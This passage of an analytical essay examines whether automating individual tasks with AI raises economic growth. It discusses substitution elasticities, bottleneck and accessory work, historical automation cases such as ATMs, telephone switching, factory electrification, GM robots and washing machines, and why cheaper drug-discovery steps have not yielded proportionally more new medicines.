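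The share of tasks done by people might also shrink towards zero without reaching it. Better machines then lower capital's share of income by reducing the share of spending on tasks they already do, which is the Baumol effect, while automating more tasks raises it. In Jones and Tonetti's main version the two effects balance, and capital's share settles at about 36 percent. Growth may settle or explode, depending on how strongly extra output speeds up invention. In *Data-Driven Automation* (2026), Farboodi, Koh and Xia model machines that improve with data. The spread of automation outweighs the Baumol effect in their model, so capital's share keeps rising even though tasks are complements. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026), which reviews this literature, describes another model in which growth can explode despite bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough.

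We cannot distinguish these cases using past data. Jones and Tonetti assume a value for the share of tasks that machines never do. In their simulation, which they fit to the history of American business, the three paths look the same for 75 years. Economists with the same view of the present could therefore still disagree about whether growth eventually explodes.

### What values of σ have economists measured?

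Nobody has measured σ between tasks for a whole economy, but economists have often estimated σ between capital and labour. Jones and Tonetti argue that these estimates set an upper limit on σ between tasks. When wages rise, firms use more machines partly by moving tasks from people to machines, so the capital-labour figure includes automation as well as substitution between tasks. Jones and Tonetti use 0.3 for σ between tasks.

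Estimates of the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor vary with the method. In *Measuring Capital-Labor Substitution*, Gechert, Havranek and colleagues found an average of 0.9 across 3,186 estimates from 121 studies. They attributed the high average to journals' preference for certain results, comparisons between countries, and equations that leave out firms' demand for capital. Without these problems, the average is 0.3. Oberfield and Raval, who build up the national figure from plant data, cite an estimate of 1.25 by Karabarbounis and Neiman, which also relies on comparisons between countries.

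Better estimation methods alone cannot settle the value of σ, the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour. Young (2025), in *Cointegrated Factor Augmenting Productivity Growth and Task Based Technical Change*, reports that from 1987 to 2021, capital per unit of labour in the US private sector grew by 1.7 percent a year, while wages grew by 0.9 percent a year relative to the cost of capital. These figures fit exactly if σ is about 1.9 and technical progress raised the productivity of capital and labour equally. They also fit exactly if σ is 0.5 and labour's productivity grew 2.5 percentage points a year faster than capital's. Economists proved in the 1970s that data of this kind cannot distinguish between such explanations without a further assumption.

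Young assumes that shocks to the productivity of different inputs are unrelated, an assumption he calls heroic. His preferred estimates of σ for American industries are then around one half. When he holds each input's share of income at its average, values of about 1.4 or 1.5 fit equally well, and only the changes in those shares favour the lower figure. A low σ oddly implies that capital has been getting less productive, although machines have plainly been improving. Young points out that the task-based model explains this, because automation spreads the same capital over more tasks.

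A more direct piece of evidence is the share of income that goes to owners of computers. If computing were a good substitute for everything else, its collapse in price should have raised that share. Jones and Tonetti show that it rose from about 3.7 to 4.3 percent of income in the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0 percent, although computers have spread everywhere. (The series comes from a 2024 release, so it misses most of the recent spending on data centres for AI.)

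By contrast, *On the Elasticity of Substitution between Labor and ICT and IP Capital* (Jerbashian, 2024) finds that computing equipment and intellectual property, taken together, were substitutes for labour, with σ above 1, in nine European countries from 1996 to 2020. AI is closer to this kind of capital than to a factory building. But Jones and Tonetti's point applies here too, because if software replaces clerks task by task, the measured σ between software and labour will be high even when the clerks' tasks and everyone else's remain complements.

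Other studies look at the inputs that firms buy from one another. *The Macroeconomic Cost of Network Impedance* (2026) estimates a separate σ for each of 174 American sectors and gets a mean of 0.49, with 86 percent of them below 1. About 14 percent of the estimates are zero or negative, which suggests a lot of noise, since σ cannot be negative. Gosselin (2026) finds that σ varies widely across sectors and that a single figure for all of them understates the σ of the typical sector.

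Even if σ is below 1, its exact value matters a great deal when s is large. Young cites a review of American studies by Knoblach, Roessler and Zwerschke that puts plausible values between 0.45 and 0.87. When s is a third of GDP, Jones and Tonetti's formula gives a gain of 39 percent at the low end of that range and a fifteenfold increase at the high end. For software, which is 2 percent of GDP, the gain is only about 2 to 14 percent.

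### Would redesigning the work raise σ?

People who expect AI to have large effects often reply that these figures describe how firms organise work today, and that given time, a firm can redesign a process so that it no longer needs the slow step. Some evidence suggests that substitution is easier in the long run and between similar inputs. Peter and Ruane, in *The Aggregate Importance of Intermediate Input Substitutability*, studied Indian factories after the government permanently cut tariffs in the early 1990s. They found that σ was well above 1 between eight broad categories of materials, so factories readily replaced one material with another. But σ was below 1 between energy, materials and services, even over the long run.

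Consumers can also get around a bottleneck by accepting a substitute. Baumol noted that the mass media had produced close substitutes for live performance, with spectacular gains in productivity, even though a horn quintet still needed as many players as before.

Jones and Tonetti account for redesign differently. They define tasks broadly enough that people have always done them, such as tilling the soil, and treat the hand tool, the ox and the satellite-guided tractor as successive ways of doing the same task. A redesign then counts as higher productivity in a task, or as its automation, and σ doesn't change. The difference is partly one of definition. If a hospital replaces a nurse's night rounds with sensors, one economist will say that sensors substitute for rounds, and another that the hospital has automated the task of watching patients. Both will predict a gain. Their predictions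 will differ only if they disagree about whether something can do the job of the slow step, and they can't settle that from economy-wide estimates of σ when the technology is still new.

Those who expect slow effects can reasonably reply that the historical estimates of σ already cover decades of reorganisation, including the spread of email and supermarkets, and that most are still below 1. Those who expect faster effects can answer that past machines left most thinking to people, so there are few past cases in which redesigning the work took little human effort. Neither argument settles the value of σ for AI, but the historical estimates are the better starting point for a forecast of the next few years, because redesign takes time.

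### Bottleneck work and accessory work

A task that people never stop doing limits growth only if growth requires it. *We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) builds a model around this distinction. It defines work as a bottleneck if output cannot grow without limit unless the amount or value of that work also does. Restrepo's examples include producing energy, advancing science and keeping order. The amount of other work can stay fixed while the economy grows, without its price ever becoming exorbitant. He suggests arts and crafts, hospitality and perhaps academic economics as examples. Restrepo called this accessory work in a July 2025 draft and supplementary work in the October version.

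He assumes that some finite amount of computing power can do any kind of work, which is his definition of artificial general intelligence (AGI), and that computing power grows without limit. Under these assumptions, machines end up doing all bottleneck work. If people still did one such task, its value would rise as everything else expanded, until it exceeded the cost of the computing power needed to do it. Firms would then automate the task. The value of accessory work has a ceiling, so automating it may never be worthwhile.

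Once that has happened, people and computers add to output separately, and output grows as fast as computing power. A worker's wage is at most the value of the computing power it would take to replace them. Wages stay positive, and Restrepo expects them to be higher on average than before AGI, but they stop growing with the economy, and labour's share of income falls towards zero. Fortune (2026) reported the paper as an argument that most human work won't be automated, but Restrepo writes more cautiously that the model "opens up the intriguing possibility" that much of today's work is inessential to growth.

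The distinction affects what we can conclude from a list of the tasks people still do. In Jones and Tonetti's model, leaving 5 percent of tasks to people eventually holds the whole economy to very slow growth. In Restrepo's, those tasks might not limit growth at all if they are accessory. The models differ because the constant-elasticity formula leaves no room for accessory work. With any finite σ, the value of a task that stays fixed rises without limit as the rest grows, even if the task never caps output. The question is therefore whether the price of the remaining human work would keep rising. Baumol gives examples of both outcomes. Teaching became steadily more expensive and people kept buying it, which looks like a bottleneck, while hand-worked furniture shrank to a luxury trade and the economy kept growing.

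Restrepo assumes that computers can do everything. Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, give sport as a counterexample, because people pay to watch a human being struggle. Restrepo's answer to objections of this kind is that enough computing power makes up for a missing human touch. He asks whether parents would refuse a far better diagnosis for a sick child because a machine made it. His argument is convincing for medicine but much less so for sport. Thompson and colleagues also point out that Restrepo's assumption is stronger than he needs. Growth can continue without limit if machines can do some set of tasks that is sufficient for it, even if people keep other tasks for themselves.

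Their stronger objection is to how the model treats everything other than labour and computing. Rare minerals, land and energy could become the bottleneck once human work no longer is, and AI would then have to find replacements for those too. As people get richer, they shift their spending towards things like healthcare and education, so work that seems accessory now might not stay so.

Bara (2025), in *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model*, considers the case where machines can never do some essential physical task. In his example, physical and cognitive work each account for half of output, and workers keep half of all income indefinitely while the economy continues to grow with computing power. That result depends on his assumption that σ = 1 between the two kinds of work. With σ below 1, the physical task would cap output, and nearly all income would go to the people doing it. If machines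 can do the physical task but only at great expense, workers' share of income eventually falls to zero, after about 92 years by his rough estimate.

Restrepo's results describe where the economy ends up but not when. He takes the growth of computing power as given, and Thompson and colleagues think this leaves out the hardest part. Annual gains in the performance of ordinary processors fell from 52 percent in 1994–2003 to 4 percent in 2015–2018, though the graphics chips that run AI kept improving for longer. Firms will also keep employing people wherever a machine that could do the task costs more. For tasks that computer vision could already do, Thompson and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that human labour would remain cheaper in many cases for decades, even if the cost of automation halved every year.

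## Past automation that left the headline outcome unchanged

The models above give several reasons why automating a task could hardly change the final result. With historical cases, we know what happened. In each of the five below, people expected a large change from automating one task, but the change came decades late, came from a different technology, or never came.

### Cash machines and bank tellers

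A Chemical Bank branch on Long Island installed the first cash machine in an American bank in 1969, according to Conversable Economist. American banks had about 100,000 machines by 1990 and 400,000 by 2015. *Why ATMs didn't kill bank teller jobs, but the iPhone did* (Oks, 2026) puts a bank's cost per transaction at 27 cents with a machine and $1.07 with a teller. It seemed obvious that banks would soon employ far fewer tellers, and in 2011 President Obama was still citing cash machines as an example of businesses managing with fewer workers.

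The number of bank tellers rose as ATMs spread. According to econlife (2015), it grew from 500,000 in 1985 to 527,000 in 2002, while the number of ATMs grew from 60,000 to 352,000. The University of Michigan gives just under 300,000 teller jobs in 1970 and about 600,000 by 2010.

Bessen (2015) reports in *Tellers, toil and technology* that, as ATMs spread, the average urban bank branch went from 20 tellers in 1988 to 13 in 2004. Smaller staffs made branches cheaper to run, so banks competing for customers opened more of them, and the number of urban branches rose by 43 percent. The total number of tellers in urban branches therefore fell by only about 7 percent (0.65 × 1.43 ≈ 0.93), when it would have fallen by 35 percent had the number of branches stayed the same. Tellers also spent less of their time handling cash and more of it selling loans and other services.

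Cash machines may not fully explain the new branches. Conversable Economist points out that many states were relaxing their limits on branches in the 1980s and 1990s. If banks would have expanded anyway, the machines left fewer teller jobs than there would otherwise have been, and the expansion hid the loss.

After 2010 the number of full-time tellers fell, by Oks's count, from 332,000 to 235,000 in 2016 and 164,000 in 2022. (The University of Michigan's figure for 2010 is much higher, presumably because it includes part-time jobs.) Oks blames the smartphone. The cash machine took over some of the teller's tasks, but customers still came to the branch, so the bank could find other work for its tellers. Once customers could bank on their phones, they had little reason to come, and the tellers' remaining tasks disappeared too.

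Data on branches support part of this argument. Keil and Ongena's *The demise of branch banking* counts 90,783 branches at the peak in 2009 and 12 percent fewer by 2020. The Richmond Fed (2025) puts the total fall since 2010 at roughly 20,000, or about 22 percent. If every surviving branch had kept its full-time tellers, closures on that scale would have removed about 73,000 of the 168,000 jobs that disappeared, so most of the loss happened in branches that stayed open. That is compatible with Oks's argument, since a branch with fewer visitors needs fewer tellers, but it may also reflect a switch to part-time staff. Keil and Ongena also find that mergers and the weakness of some banks were strongly associated with branch numbers, so phones are probably a large part of the explanation but unlikely to be all of it.

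### Telephone operators at AT&T

Banks could add cash machines to existing branches. AT&T, the dominant American telephone company for most of the twentieth century, had a much harder time replacing its operators, who connected calls by plugging wires into a switchboard. Almon Strowger invented a mechanical switch in 1889, and in about 1917 AT&T's engineers expected the machines to cut the need for operators by 70 to 80 percent. The company installed its first dial telephones in 1919, in Norfolk, Virginia, and replaced its last local operators in 1978, on Santa Catalina Island in California.

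Feigenbaum and Gross (2023), in *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*, attribute the delay to the operators' other work and to the changes that dialing required. Operators timed calls, wrote billing tickets, found numbers, and helped callers who were lost or in trouble. Customers asked for exchanges by name, but the dial had only numbers, so letters were added to let callers spell the start of the name. AT&T also had to issue new telephones and directories, rewire exchanges or move them to new buildings, and teach the public to dial. Because dialing shifted the cost of a call from wages to equipment, AT&T had to change its accounts, and regulators had to approve any change in prices. Even after the company had a standard procedure, converting an exchange took two to three years of preparation.

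Feigenbaum and Gross call a task like this, which enters into many of a firm's activities, an integral task. In their model, each activity needs one task of its own plus the integral task. Automating either one lowers the activity's cost by α/2, and using the same technology for both, whether manual or automatic, lowers it by a further β. Suppose α is 0.2, β is 0.15, and an activity costs 1 before any savings. With both tasks manual, the cost is 0.85. If the firm automates only the integral task, it saves 0.1 but loses the 0.15 saving from using the same technology, so the cost rises to 0.90. If it automates both, the cost falls to 0.65. Whenever β is larger than α/2, automating the integral task alone raises the cost, even if the machine is free.

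This explains the late start better than it explains the whole ninety years. For much of the first thirty, the machines were not good enough. AT&T's trials in the early 1900s showed no real savings, and mechanical switching didn't match the operators' speed and accuracy until the late 1910s. Market size explains most of the next sixty years. The number of possible connections grows roughly with the square of the number of subscribers, and exceeds a billion with 45,000 subscribers. Manual switching therefore became increasingly expensive in big cities, while automation would have saved little in small towns. By 1940, 98 percent of the 50 largest cities in Feigenbaum and Gross's study had at least some dial service, compared with 7 percent of those outside the top 500.

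As a regulated monopoly, AT&T may have had little reason to automate quickly. Feigenbaum and Gross argue that regulation encouraged it to buy equipment, because it could use the investment to justify higher rates. They seem right about regulation, but because one firm dominated the industry, we can't tell how fast competing firms would have automated.

The machines had a large effect where they were installed. Feigenbaum and Gross compared American cities before and after they switched to dial service, using census records from 1910 to 1940. In cities of up to 100,000 people, the number of operators fell by nearly half and total telephone employment by about 30 percent, while the number of mechanics, clerks and managers grew. The drop in operators was smaller than the engineers had predicted because operators still handled long-distance calls, enquiries and emergencies.

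### Electric motors in factories

Factories took a long time to benefit from electric power for a similar reason. The economic historian Paul David made this example well known in his 1990 paper *The Dynamo and the Computer*, when economists were puzzled that computers had done so little for productivity. In 1899, almost two decades after the first central power stations opened, electric motors supplied less than 5 percent of the mechanical power in American factories. Their share took about twenty more years to reach half, and manufacturing productivity surged only in the 1920s.

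A steam-powered factory had one large engine that turned a long shaft under the ceiling, and belts ran from the shaft to the machines. Owners built upwards to keep the shafts short and placed machines by how much power they needed. The whole system had to turn even if only a few machines were working. At first, many owners replaced the steam engine with an electric motor and kept the shafts and belts. This saved some fuel but did not change how the work was done.

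The larger gains came when each machine had its own motor. Managers could then arrange machines in the order of the work, stop one without stopping the others, and use lighter, single-story buildings, where materials were easier to move. But this required a new factory, and owners whose old factories still ran well had good reason to wait until they wore out. David estimated that the spread of these smaller motors accounted for about half of the speed-up in manufacturing productivity growth in the 1920s. The estimate comes from comparing industries, so it may include the effects of other improvements that growing industries were making at the time.

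A forecaster in 1900 who measured the effect of replacing steam engines with electric motors would have correctly found a modest fuel saving, but that saving would have been a poor guide to the effect of motors by 1929. The larger gain depended on redesigning factories around the motors, just as the insurer's payment software adds nothing until the company has automated assessment. Factory owners needed decades to make that second change.

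### Robots at General Motors

Roger Smith, who became chairman of General Motors in 1981, believed that robots would let the company build better cars more cheaply than its Japanese competitors. Tuck School of Business' *GM and the Great Automation Solution* puts the cost of his automation plan at $40–45 billion. GM's finance chief said in 1986 that the company had spent $45 billion on its whole automotive business since 1980, so robots account for only part of that figure. By 1985, internal reports showed that the Japanese cost advantage had not changed. GM's market share fell from 48 to 36 percent while Smith was in charge, although buyers' tastes and rivals' cars affected that too.

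Some of the new equipment didn't work. IndustryWeek reported that at the company's Hamtramck plant in Detroit, painting robots sprayed each other and another robot smashed the windshields it was supposed to install. The plant's manager said in 1991 that just removing unproved technology had improved production.

People usually compare this with NUMMI, a joint venture in which Toyota ran a factory in Fremont, California, that GM had closed in 1982. Toyota didn't make it a high-technology plant like Hamtramck, according to University of Texas' *Failure Reasons*. About 85 percent of the workers whom the new company hired had worked for GM at Fremont, and the same union represented them. Adler (1992), in *The ‘Learning Bureaucracy’*, reports measurements by the researcher John Krafcik of the labour needed to assemble a car:

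| Plant | Hours per car |
|---|---|
| GM Fremont, 1978 | 43.1 |
| GM Framingham | 40.7 |
| NUMMI, 1986 | 20.8 |
| Toyota Takaoka, Japan | 18.0 |

Krafcik chose Framingham because its cars and technology were fairly similar to NUMMI's, so robots are unlikely to explain why NUMMI needed half the hours. NUMMI organised the work differently. Teams of workers set and revised the exact steps of each job, anybody could repair a fault on the spot, and the plant held about two days' worth of parts instead of several weeks'. Absenteeism fell from about 25 percent under GM to an average of 2.5 percent in NUMMI's first four years.

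Adler considers other explanations for NUMMI's productivity. Toyota designed its cars to be easy to build. When Krafcik adjusted for the size of the car, its options, the number of welds, welding automation and workers' relief time, the gap between Framingham and NUMMI shrank from about 20 hours per car to 11. The workers may also have tried harder because they had already lost their jobs once, and 40 percent of the workers GM laid off at Fremont were still unemployed at the end of 1983. George Nano, chairman of the union's bargaining committee, replied that plenty of other plants had closed without such improvement, because their management had never changed.

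Robots look better in a larger survey than in the contrast between Hamtramck and NUMMI. *Integrating Technology and Human Resources for High Performance Manufacturing* (MacDuffie and Krafcik, 1992) compared 62 car plants around the world. It grouped them by how much of the work was automated and by whether they used mass production, with large stocks and narrow jobs, or lean production, with small stocks and problem-solving teams. The table gives the average hours per car and defects per 100 cars.

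| | Mass production | Lean production |
|---|---|---|
| Less automation | 41 hours, 104 defects | 35 hours, 73 defects |
| More automation | 30 hours, 79 defects | 22 hours, 49 defects |

More automated plants needed 27 percent fewer hours with mass production and 37 percent fewer with lean production. So robots did save labour on average, including in plants run much as GM ran its own. MacDuffie and Krafcik conclude that moving from low to moderate automation helps any plant, but that moving from moderate to high seems to help only if the plant is lean. The second conclusion is less certain because it relies on small groups of plants at a single point in time.

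Labour hours also leave out the cost of the machines. *The International Assembly Plant Study* (MacDuffie and Pil, 1995) states that the measure doesn't directly reveal differences in cost between plants. A factory can therefore save hours and still lose money. Robert Lutz, who was an executive at several American carmakers, thought this happened at GM, which cut workers on the line but then had to pay for expensive equipment and technicians to maintain it.

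Amdahl's law also limited how much labour the robots could save. *From Fixed to Flexible* (MacDuffie and Pil, 1996) divides the labour in the least automated plants into 31 percent for the body shop (mostly welding), 19 percent for painting and 50 percent for final assembly. Even if machines did all the welding and painting, half of the labour would remain. By 1993–94, most plants had automated more than 80 percent of their welds, but only 1 to 2 percent of final assembly. GM, Volkswagen and Fiat had all spent heavily on automating assembly in the 1980s, with disappointing results. Some machines failed as much as 30 percent of the time, and maintenance used up much of the labour they saved. Carmakers turned to cheaper aids instead, such as carts that carry tools and parts alongside the moving car.

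By 1993–94, Japanese companies' plants in Japan had 6.8 robots for each car they could build per hour, compared with 3.2 in American companies' plants in North America. The same survey found that robots and flexible work practices together improved productivity and quality by more than the sum of their separate effects. Japanese plants had reorganised the work long before they bought programmable machines, so they gained more from the robots.

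### Washing machines and housework

A washing machine needs no such reorganisation. Feigenbaum and Gross mention automatic washers and dryers as machines that replaced labour in a simple, separate task. These machines should have been the most likely kind of automation to save time straight away.

In 1974 the sociologist Joann Vanek compared surveys in which American women recorded how they spent their time. Women without paid jobs did about 52 hours of housework a week in the 1920s and about 55 in the 1960s, although by then most homes had electricity, running water and a washing machine. The machine saved time on each load, but total time spent on laundry rose because people owned more clothes and washed them more often.

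The historian Ruth Schwartz Cowan added in *More Work for Mother* (1983) that servants, husbands, children and commercial laundries had done much of the work the appliances replaced. A family that bought a washing machine could stop paying a laundry, but the washing became the housewife's job. In both accounts the machine works as intended, and the hours of housework stay the same because the amount of work at home increases.

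Later figures weaken the story. Valerie Ramey estimated in 2009 that housework by women of working age, including those with paid jobs, fell by about 6 hours a week between 1900 and 1965 and by another 12 between 1965 and 2005. Vanek's comparison covers only women who stayed at home, a shrinking group. But men's housework rose by about 13 hours a week over the century, so the average for the whole population rose only slightly. Women's hours fell fastest when many of them were taking paid jobs, decades after the washing machine arrived, which suggests that appliances made it possible to do less housework and that something else gave people a reason to.

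### Why the outcomes stayed where they were

These histories involve four mechanisms, and each one implies something different about when the outcome will move.

| What kept the outcome in place | Where it happened | What would move the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Another step was the binding constraint | Welding robots, with final assembly still done by hand | Improving the other step |
| People bought more as the price fell | Cash machines and bank branches | Demand running out, or a technology that removes the need for the product |
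| Higher standards or competition used up the gain | Washing machines; banks competing with more branches | A better use for the time or money |
| The process needed a new design first | Telephone switching, electric motors | New plants and supporting inventions, which take time |

A case can involve more than one of them. Banks opened branches because branches had become cheaper and because their rivals were opening them too, and GM's difficulties came from how it organised work as well as from final assembly.

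For about ten years, all four cases can look the same in the data: a task gets cheaper and the headline outcome stays flat. But they call for different forecasts. If the process needs to be redesigned, the right forecast is a delay followed by a large gain. If another step is binding, automating the same task further will never help. Drug research, where many steps have become cheaper, poses the same problem.

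When demand or standards rise, people take the gain from automation in another form. Automation did a great deal to bring bank branches within customers' reach and let families wear clean clothes more often. How far demand can grow is an empirical question. Urban banks that cut tellers per branch by 35 percent would have needed 54 percent more branches to keep every teller job, but they opened only 43 percent more. Demand for computers grew enormously, but not fast enough to make up for falling prices, so computers' share of income has shrunk.

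### How a case becomes famous

All five histories are well known partly because they are surprising, and people seldom retell stories of machines that did what everyone expected. Feigenbaum and Gross mention several technologies that spread quickly and had large effects without much reorganisation, including hybrid seed corn, vaccines and antibiotics, but these rarely come up in arguments about bottlenecks. Even AT&T's history would look like an ordinary case of machines replacing workers if the account began in a medium-sized city on the day the city switched to dial.

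The lesson of a case can also depend on the years examined. *Where Have All the Tellers Gone?* (Craig 1997) described a banking industry that was growing strongly even though its employment had dropped considerably over the previous decade. In 2015 Bessen used tellers to show that automation need not destroy jobs, but by 2016 Oks's count of full-time tellers was 29 percent below its 2010 level. The story kept circulating, and Oks was responding to an interview in which Vice President J. D. Vance said that there were more tellers than when the cash machine was invented. Bessen's figures were sound for the years they covered, but anyone who took them as a forecast would have been wrong within a few years.

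A single history also lacks a comparison case. Nobody can observe American banking from 1985 to 2002 without cash machines, so the number of tellers there would have been is unknown. Comparing cities that switched to dial at different times gives better evidence than AT&T's overall history, and the survey of 62 car plants gives better evidence than NUMMI, whose success, taken alone, might suggest that robots were useless.

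The histories are good evidence that each of these mechanisms can operate on a large scale, but we can't infer from them how often automation leaves the headline outcome unchanged. That would require a list of automated tasks drawn up before anyone knew the results.

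## Drug discovery: cheaper research steps and the number of new medicines

Drug research has a longer and more complete record than any of those five histories. A company needs approval from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before it can sell a new medicine in the United States, so anyone can count the new medicines approved each year and compare that number with the industry's spending on research and development (R&D).

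The early steps of that research became far cheaper. Scannell and Bosley (2016) list some of the gains in *When Quality Beats Quantity*. DNA sequencing has become more than a billion times faster since the 1970s. In the 1980s and 1990s, combinatorial chemistry, which makes many related molecules at once, let a chemist produce perhaps 800 times as many drug-like molecules a year. Since the mid-1990s, automated screening has cut the cost of testing a collection of molecules against a protein to a tenth of what it was.

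Yet from 1950 to 2010 the number of new drugs approved per billion dollars of R&D, after inflation, halved about every nine years, a roughly hundredfold fall overall. In 2012 Jack Scannell and three colleagues named the trend Eroom's law. "Eroom" is "Moore" spelled backwards, a reference to Moore's law, the steady doubling of the number of transistors on a chip.

According to Scannell's *Eroom's Law and the decline in the productivity of biopharmaceutical R&D*, drug approvals stayed at 20 to 30 a year until about 2010, while spending rose. A bottleneck elsewhere could explain why approvals stayed flat, but not why each new drug came to cost a hundred times as much, because in Amdahl's formula speeding up one step at worst changes nothing. So either something else got worse by more than the research steps improved, or many of the apparent gains were not real.

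The series is a rough measure because FDA approval requires more today than it did in the 1960s, and because a vaccine that ends a pandemic counts the same as a drug slightly better than its rivals. But Scannell also finds a decline on several other measures, including financial returns, and a hundredfold change is too large for these problems to explain.

### The proposed causes, and the trend since 2010

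In 2012, Scannell and his colleagues proposed four causes for the decline in new drugs per dollar of research spending. The first, which they called the "better than the Beatles" problem, is that a new drug has to compete with good old drugs whose patents have expired. A new song would sell badly in the same way if listeners thought it had to beat the Beatles and could get the Beatles' records almost free. Generics rose from about a third of US prescriptions in 1994 to more than 90 percent. The second cause is regulatory caution, because safety scandals lead to new requirements and regulators seldom remove old ones. The third is that companies tended to add too many research staff and projects while profits were high. The fourth is that they relied too much on basic research and large-scale screening of molecules, expecting these to make more drugs succeed in patients.

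Of these causes, only the faith in brute force is a mistake about the binding constraint. Generics and regulators raise the standard a drug has to meet, and overspending raises the cost of each approval however well the research goes. Scannell now thinks generics are arguably the most important cause, because they push researchers away from diseases that already have good treatments and towards those where earlier research failed, such as advanced Alzheimer's.

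The decline in new drugs per dollar stopped around 2010. Approvals have since roughly doubled, but drugs per dollar have regained only a small part of the earlier fall. Each new drug also suits fewer patients on average, partly because companies work more on rare diseases.

### Why a better test beats a faster one

Scannell and Bosley wanted to know how much a research step must improve to change the number of new drugs. Their model starts with a large set of candidate molecules, a few of which would win approval if a company tested them fully. The company can't try them all on patients, so it filters them through laboratory screening, then animal studies and other preclinical tests, and finally trials in people.

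Each filter multiplies the ratio of good candidates to bad ones by the share of good candidates that pass divided by the share of bad candidates that pass. If half the good ones and 5 percent of the bad ones pass, the ratio improves tenfold. Three such filters improve it a thousandfold, but if one of them also passes half of the bad candidates, that filter doesn't improve the ratio at all.

How well a filter works depends on what Scannell and Bosley call its predictive validity, which is how closely the test's ranking of candidates would match their ranking in patients. They measure it as a correlation, where 0 means the test is uninformative about patients and 1 means the rankings agree perfectly. Faster testing helps because a company that can test more candidates can be choosier. To accept only the best one in 1,000, it has to test about 1,000 for each one it accepts.

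Suppose one candidate in 100 would work in people. The model then gives these chances that an accepted candidate will work:

| Candidates tested for each one accepted | Correlation 0.2 | Correlation 0.3 | Correlation 0.4 | Correlation 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 5% | 8% | 14% | 23% |
| 10,000 | 6% | 12% | 21% | 35% |
| 100,000 | 7% | 15% | 28% | 46% |

With a correlation of 0.4, testing ten times as many candidates raises the chance from 14 to 21 percent. Improving the correlation to 0.5 raises it to 23 percent with the original number of candidates. With a correlation of 0.2, testing a hundred times as many candidates raises the chance only from 5 to 7 percent, and raising the correlation by 0.1 would help more. So if an industry learned to screen a hundred times faster while the correlation of its tests fell from 0.3 to 0.2, it would end up slightly worse off. Scannell and Bosley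 add that most people in drug discovery would regard a change of 0.1 as small or would be unable to detect it.

This is because a high score in the laboratory depends partly on the drug and partly on the laboratory. Choosing a marathon team by sprinting speed would have the same weakness. Timing a million people instead of a thousand would find faster sprinters, but few better marathon runners.

The best score also rises slowly as the number of candidates grows. On average, the best of 1,000 candidates scores about 3.2 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 10,000 scores about 3.9 above it, which is 19 percent higher for ten times as many candidates. The expected effect in patients is the score multiplied by the correlation, so raising the correlation from 0.4 to 0.5 increases the effect by 25 percent.

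Adding more tests is a poor way to make up for weak ones. If a tenth of the candidates pass each test and a tenth would work, one test that correlates 0.9 with results in patients finds a good drug for every 14 candidates screened. Three tests in a row with correlations of 0.6 need 70 candidates per good drug, and a larger share of the drugs they accept are bad. A second test can make selection worse if it largely repeats the first and is only weakly related to results in patients, because it then favours candidates that did well in the first test for irrelevant reasons. Agreement between two laboratory models therefore does not show that either is a good predictor.

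Scannell and Bosley suggest that the average test got worse because the good ones led to effective drugs and were then no longer needed. Animal models of bacterial infection and high blood pressure picked out drugs that worked in people. Those drugs became cheap generics, and companies had little reason to keep using the models. Most of the remaining diseases, like Alzheimer's, have no good model. By contrast, researchers in the 1950s and 1960s tested few compounds but often tried them on patients early, in ways that would horrify people today, so their results were highly relevant to patients.

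This explanation is a hypothesis. Nobody has measured how these correlations changed over the decades, and measuring one precisely would require giving patients many drugs that the tests had rejected. The model shows only that a modest decline in validity could have cancelled enormous gains in speed. The recovery since 2010 fits the hypothesis, though, because it was strongest in rare diseases and some cancers with simple genetic causes, where genetics had improved the disease models.

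### Which stage matters most

Drug companies test a new medicine in three phases. In phase 1, they give it to 20 to 100 people to check safety and dose. In phase 2, they give it to up to several hundred patients, in the first real test of whether it works. In phase 3, they compare it with the alternatives in 300 to 3,000 patients.

A 2026 article on AI by Andreas Bender and colleagues, including Scannell, in *Nature Reviews Drug Discovery* compared equal improvements in speed, cost and success at each stage. Higher success in clinical trials helped most, especially around phase 2, according to their co-author David Shaywitz (2026, in *AI in Drug R&D*).

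A hypothetical company shows why. It takes 100 drugs into trials. Of these, 60 percent pass phase 1, 30 percent of those pass phase 2 and 60 percent of those pass phase 3, so about 11 win approval. The cost per drug entering each stage is $15 million for early research, $10 million for phase 1, $40 million for phase 2 and $200 million for phase 3.

| What improves by 20 percent | Cost per approved drug |
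|---|---|
| Nothing | $787 million |
| Cost of early research | $759 million |
| Failure rate in phase 1 | $760 million |
| Cost of phase 3 | $720 million |
| Failure rate in phase 3 | $694 million |
| Failure rate in phase 2 | $643 million |

Most of the company's drugs fail in phase 2. Cutting that failure rate from 70 to 56 percent raises the share that pass from 30 to 44 percent, which increases approvals by almost half, although the company has to pay for more phase 3 trials. Making early research free would lower the cost to $648 million, about the same as that one-fifth cut in phase 2 failures. The calculation assumes that the drugs entering phase 2 are better. If the company only lowered the pass mark, the weak drugs would fail in phase 3 instead, where each trial costs five times as much.

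Szalay, a more optimistic author from an AI drug company, agrees that reducing failures is generally the best option, except in the earliest steps, where running fewer experiments saves more. Szalay estimates that lowering the failure rate by 20 percent at every step would halve the cost of a project.

Most AI work, however, concentrates on finding molecules that bind to a chosen protein, because researchers have plenty of labelled data for that task. Bender and colleagues note that public databases already hold more than a million molecules known to be biologically active, while only thousands of drugs have reached the market. This suggests that binding molecules are no longer scarce. Bender and colleagues also describe the evidence that AI has affected clinical results as "disappointingly limited." Scannell co-wrote the article, so it is not independent support for his earlier work, and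 the trial results are better evidence.

### AI-designed drugs in human trials

Any count of AI-designed drugs is rough because there is no agreed standard for the term. A company may have used AI to choose a drug's target, to design the molecule, or only to predict how the molecule would behave.

The best-known success rates come from Jayatunga and colleagues, who examined 75 compounds that had entered trials since 2015. By 2023, 67 of the 75 were still in trials, mostly in phase 1 or phase 2, according to *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery*. For the compounds that had results, *The Omics‐Driven Machine Learning Path to Cost‐Effective Precision Medicine* gives these success rates:

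| | Succeeded | Rate | Range the sample allows | Usual industry rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 | 21 of 24 | 88% | 68–97% | 40–65% |
| Phase 2 | 4 of 10 | 40% | 12–74% | about 40% |

The ranges are 95 percent confidence intervals. The phase 1 result looks like a real advantage over the usual rate, but the phase 2 sample is too small to rule out either a large improvement or a serious decline. Even the phase 1 advantage depends on which usual rate is used for comparison. The FDA says about 70 percent of drugs move on from phase 1, which would be about 17 of 24 drugs.

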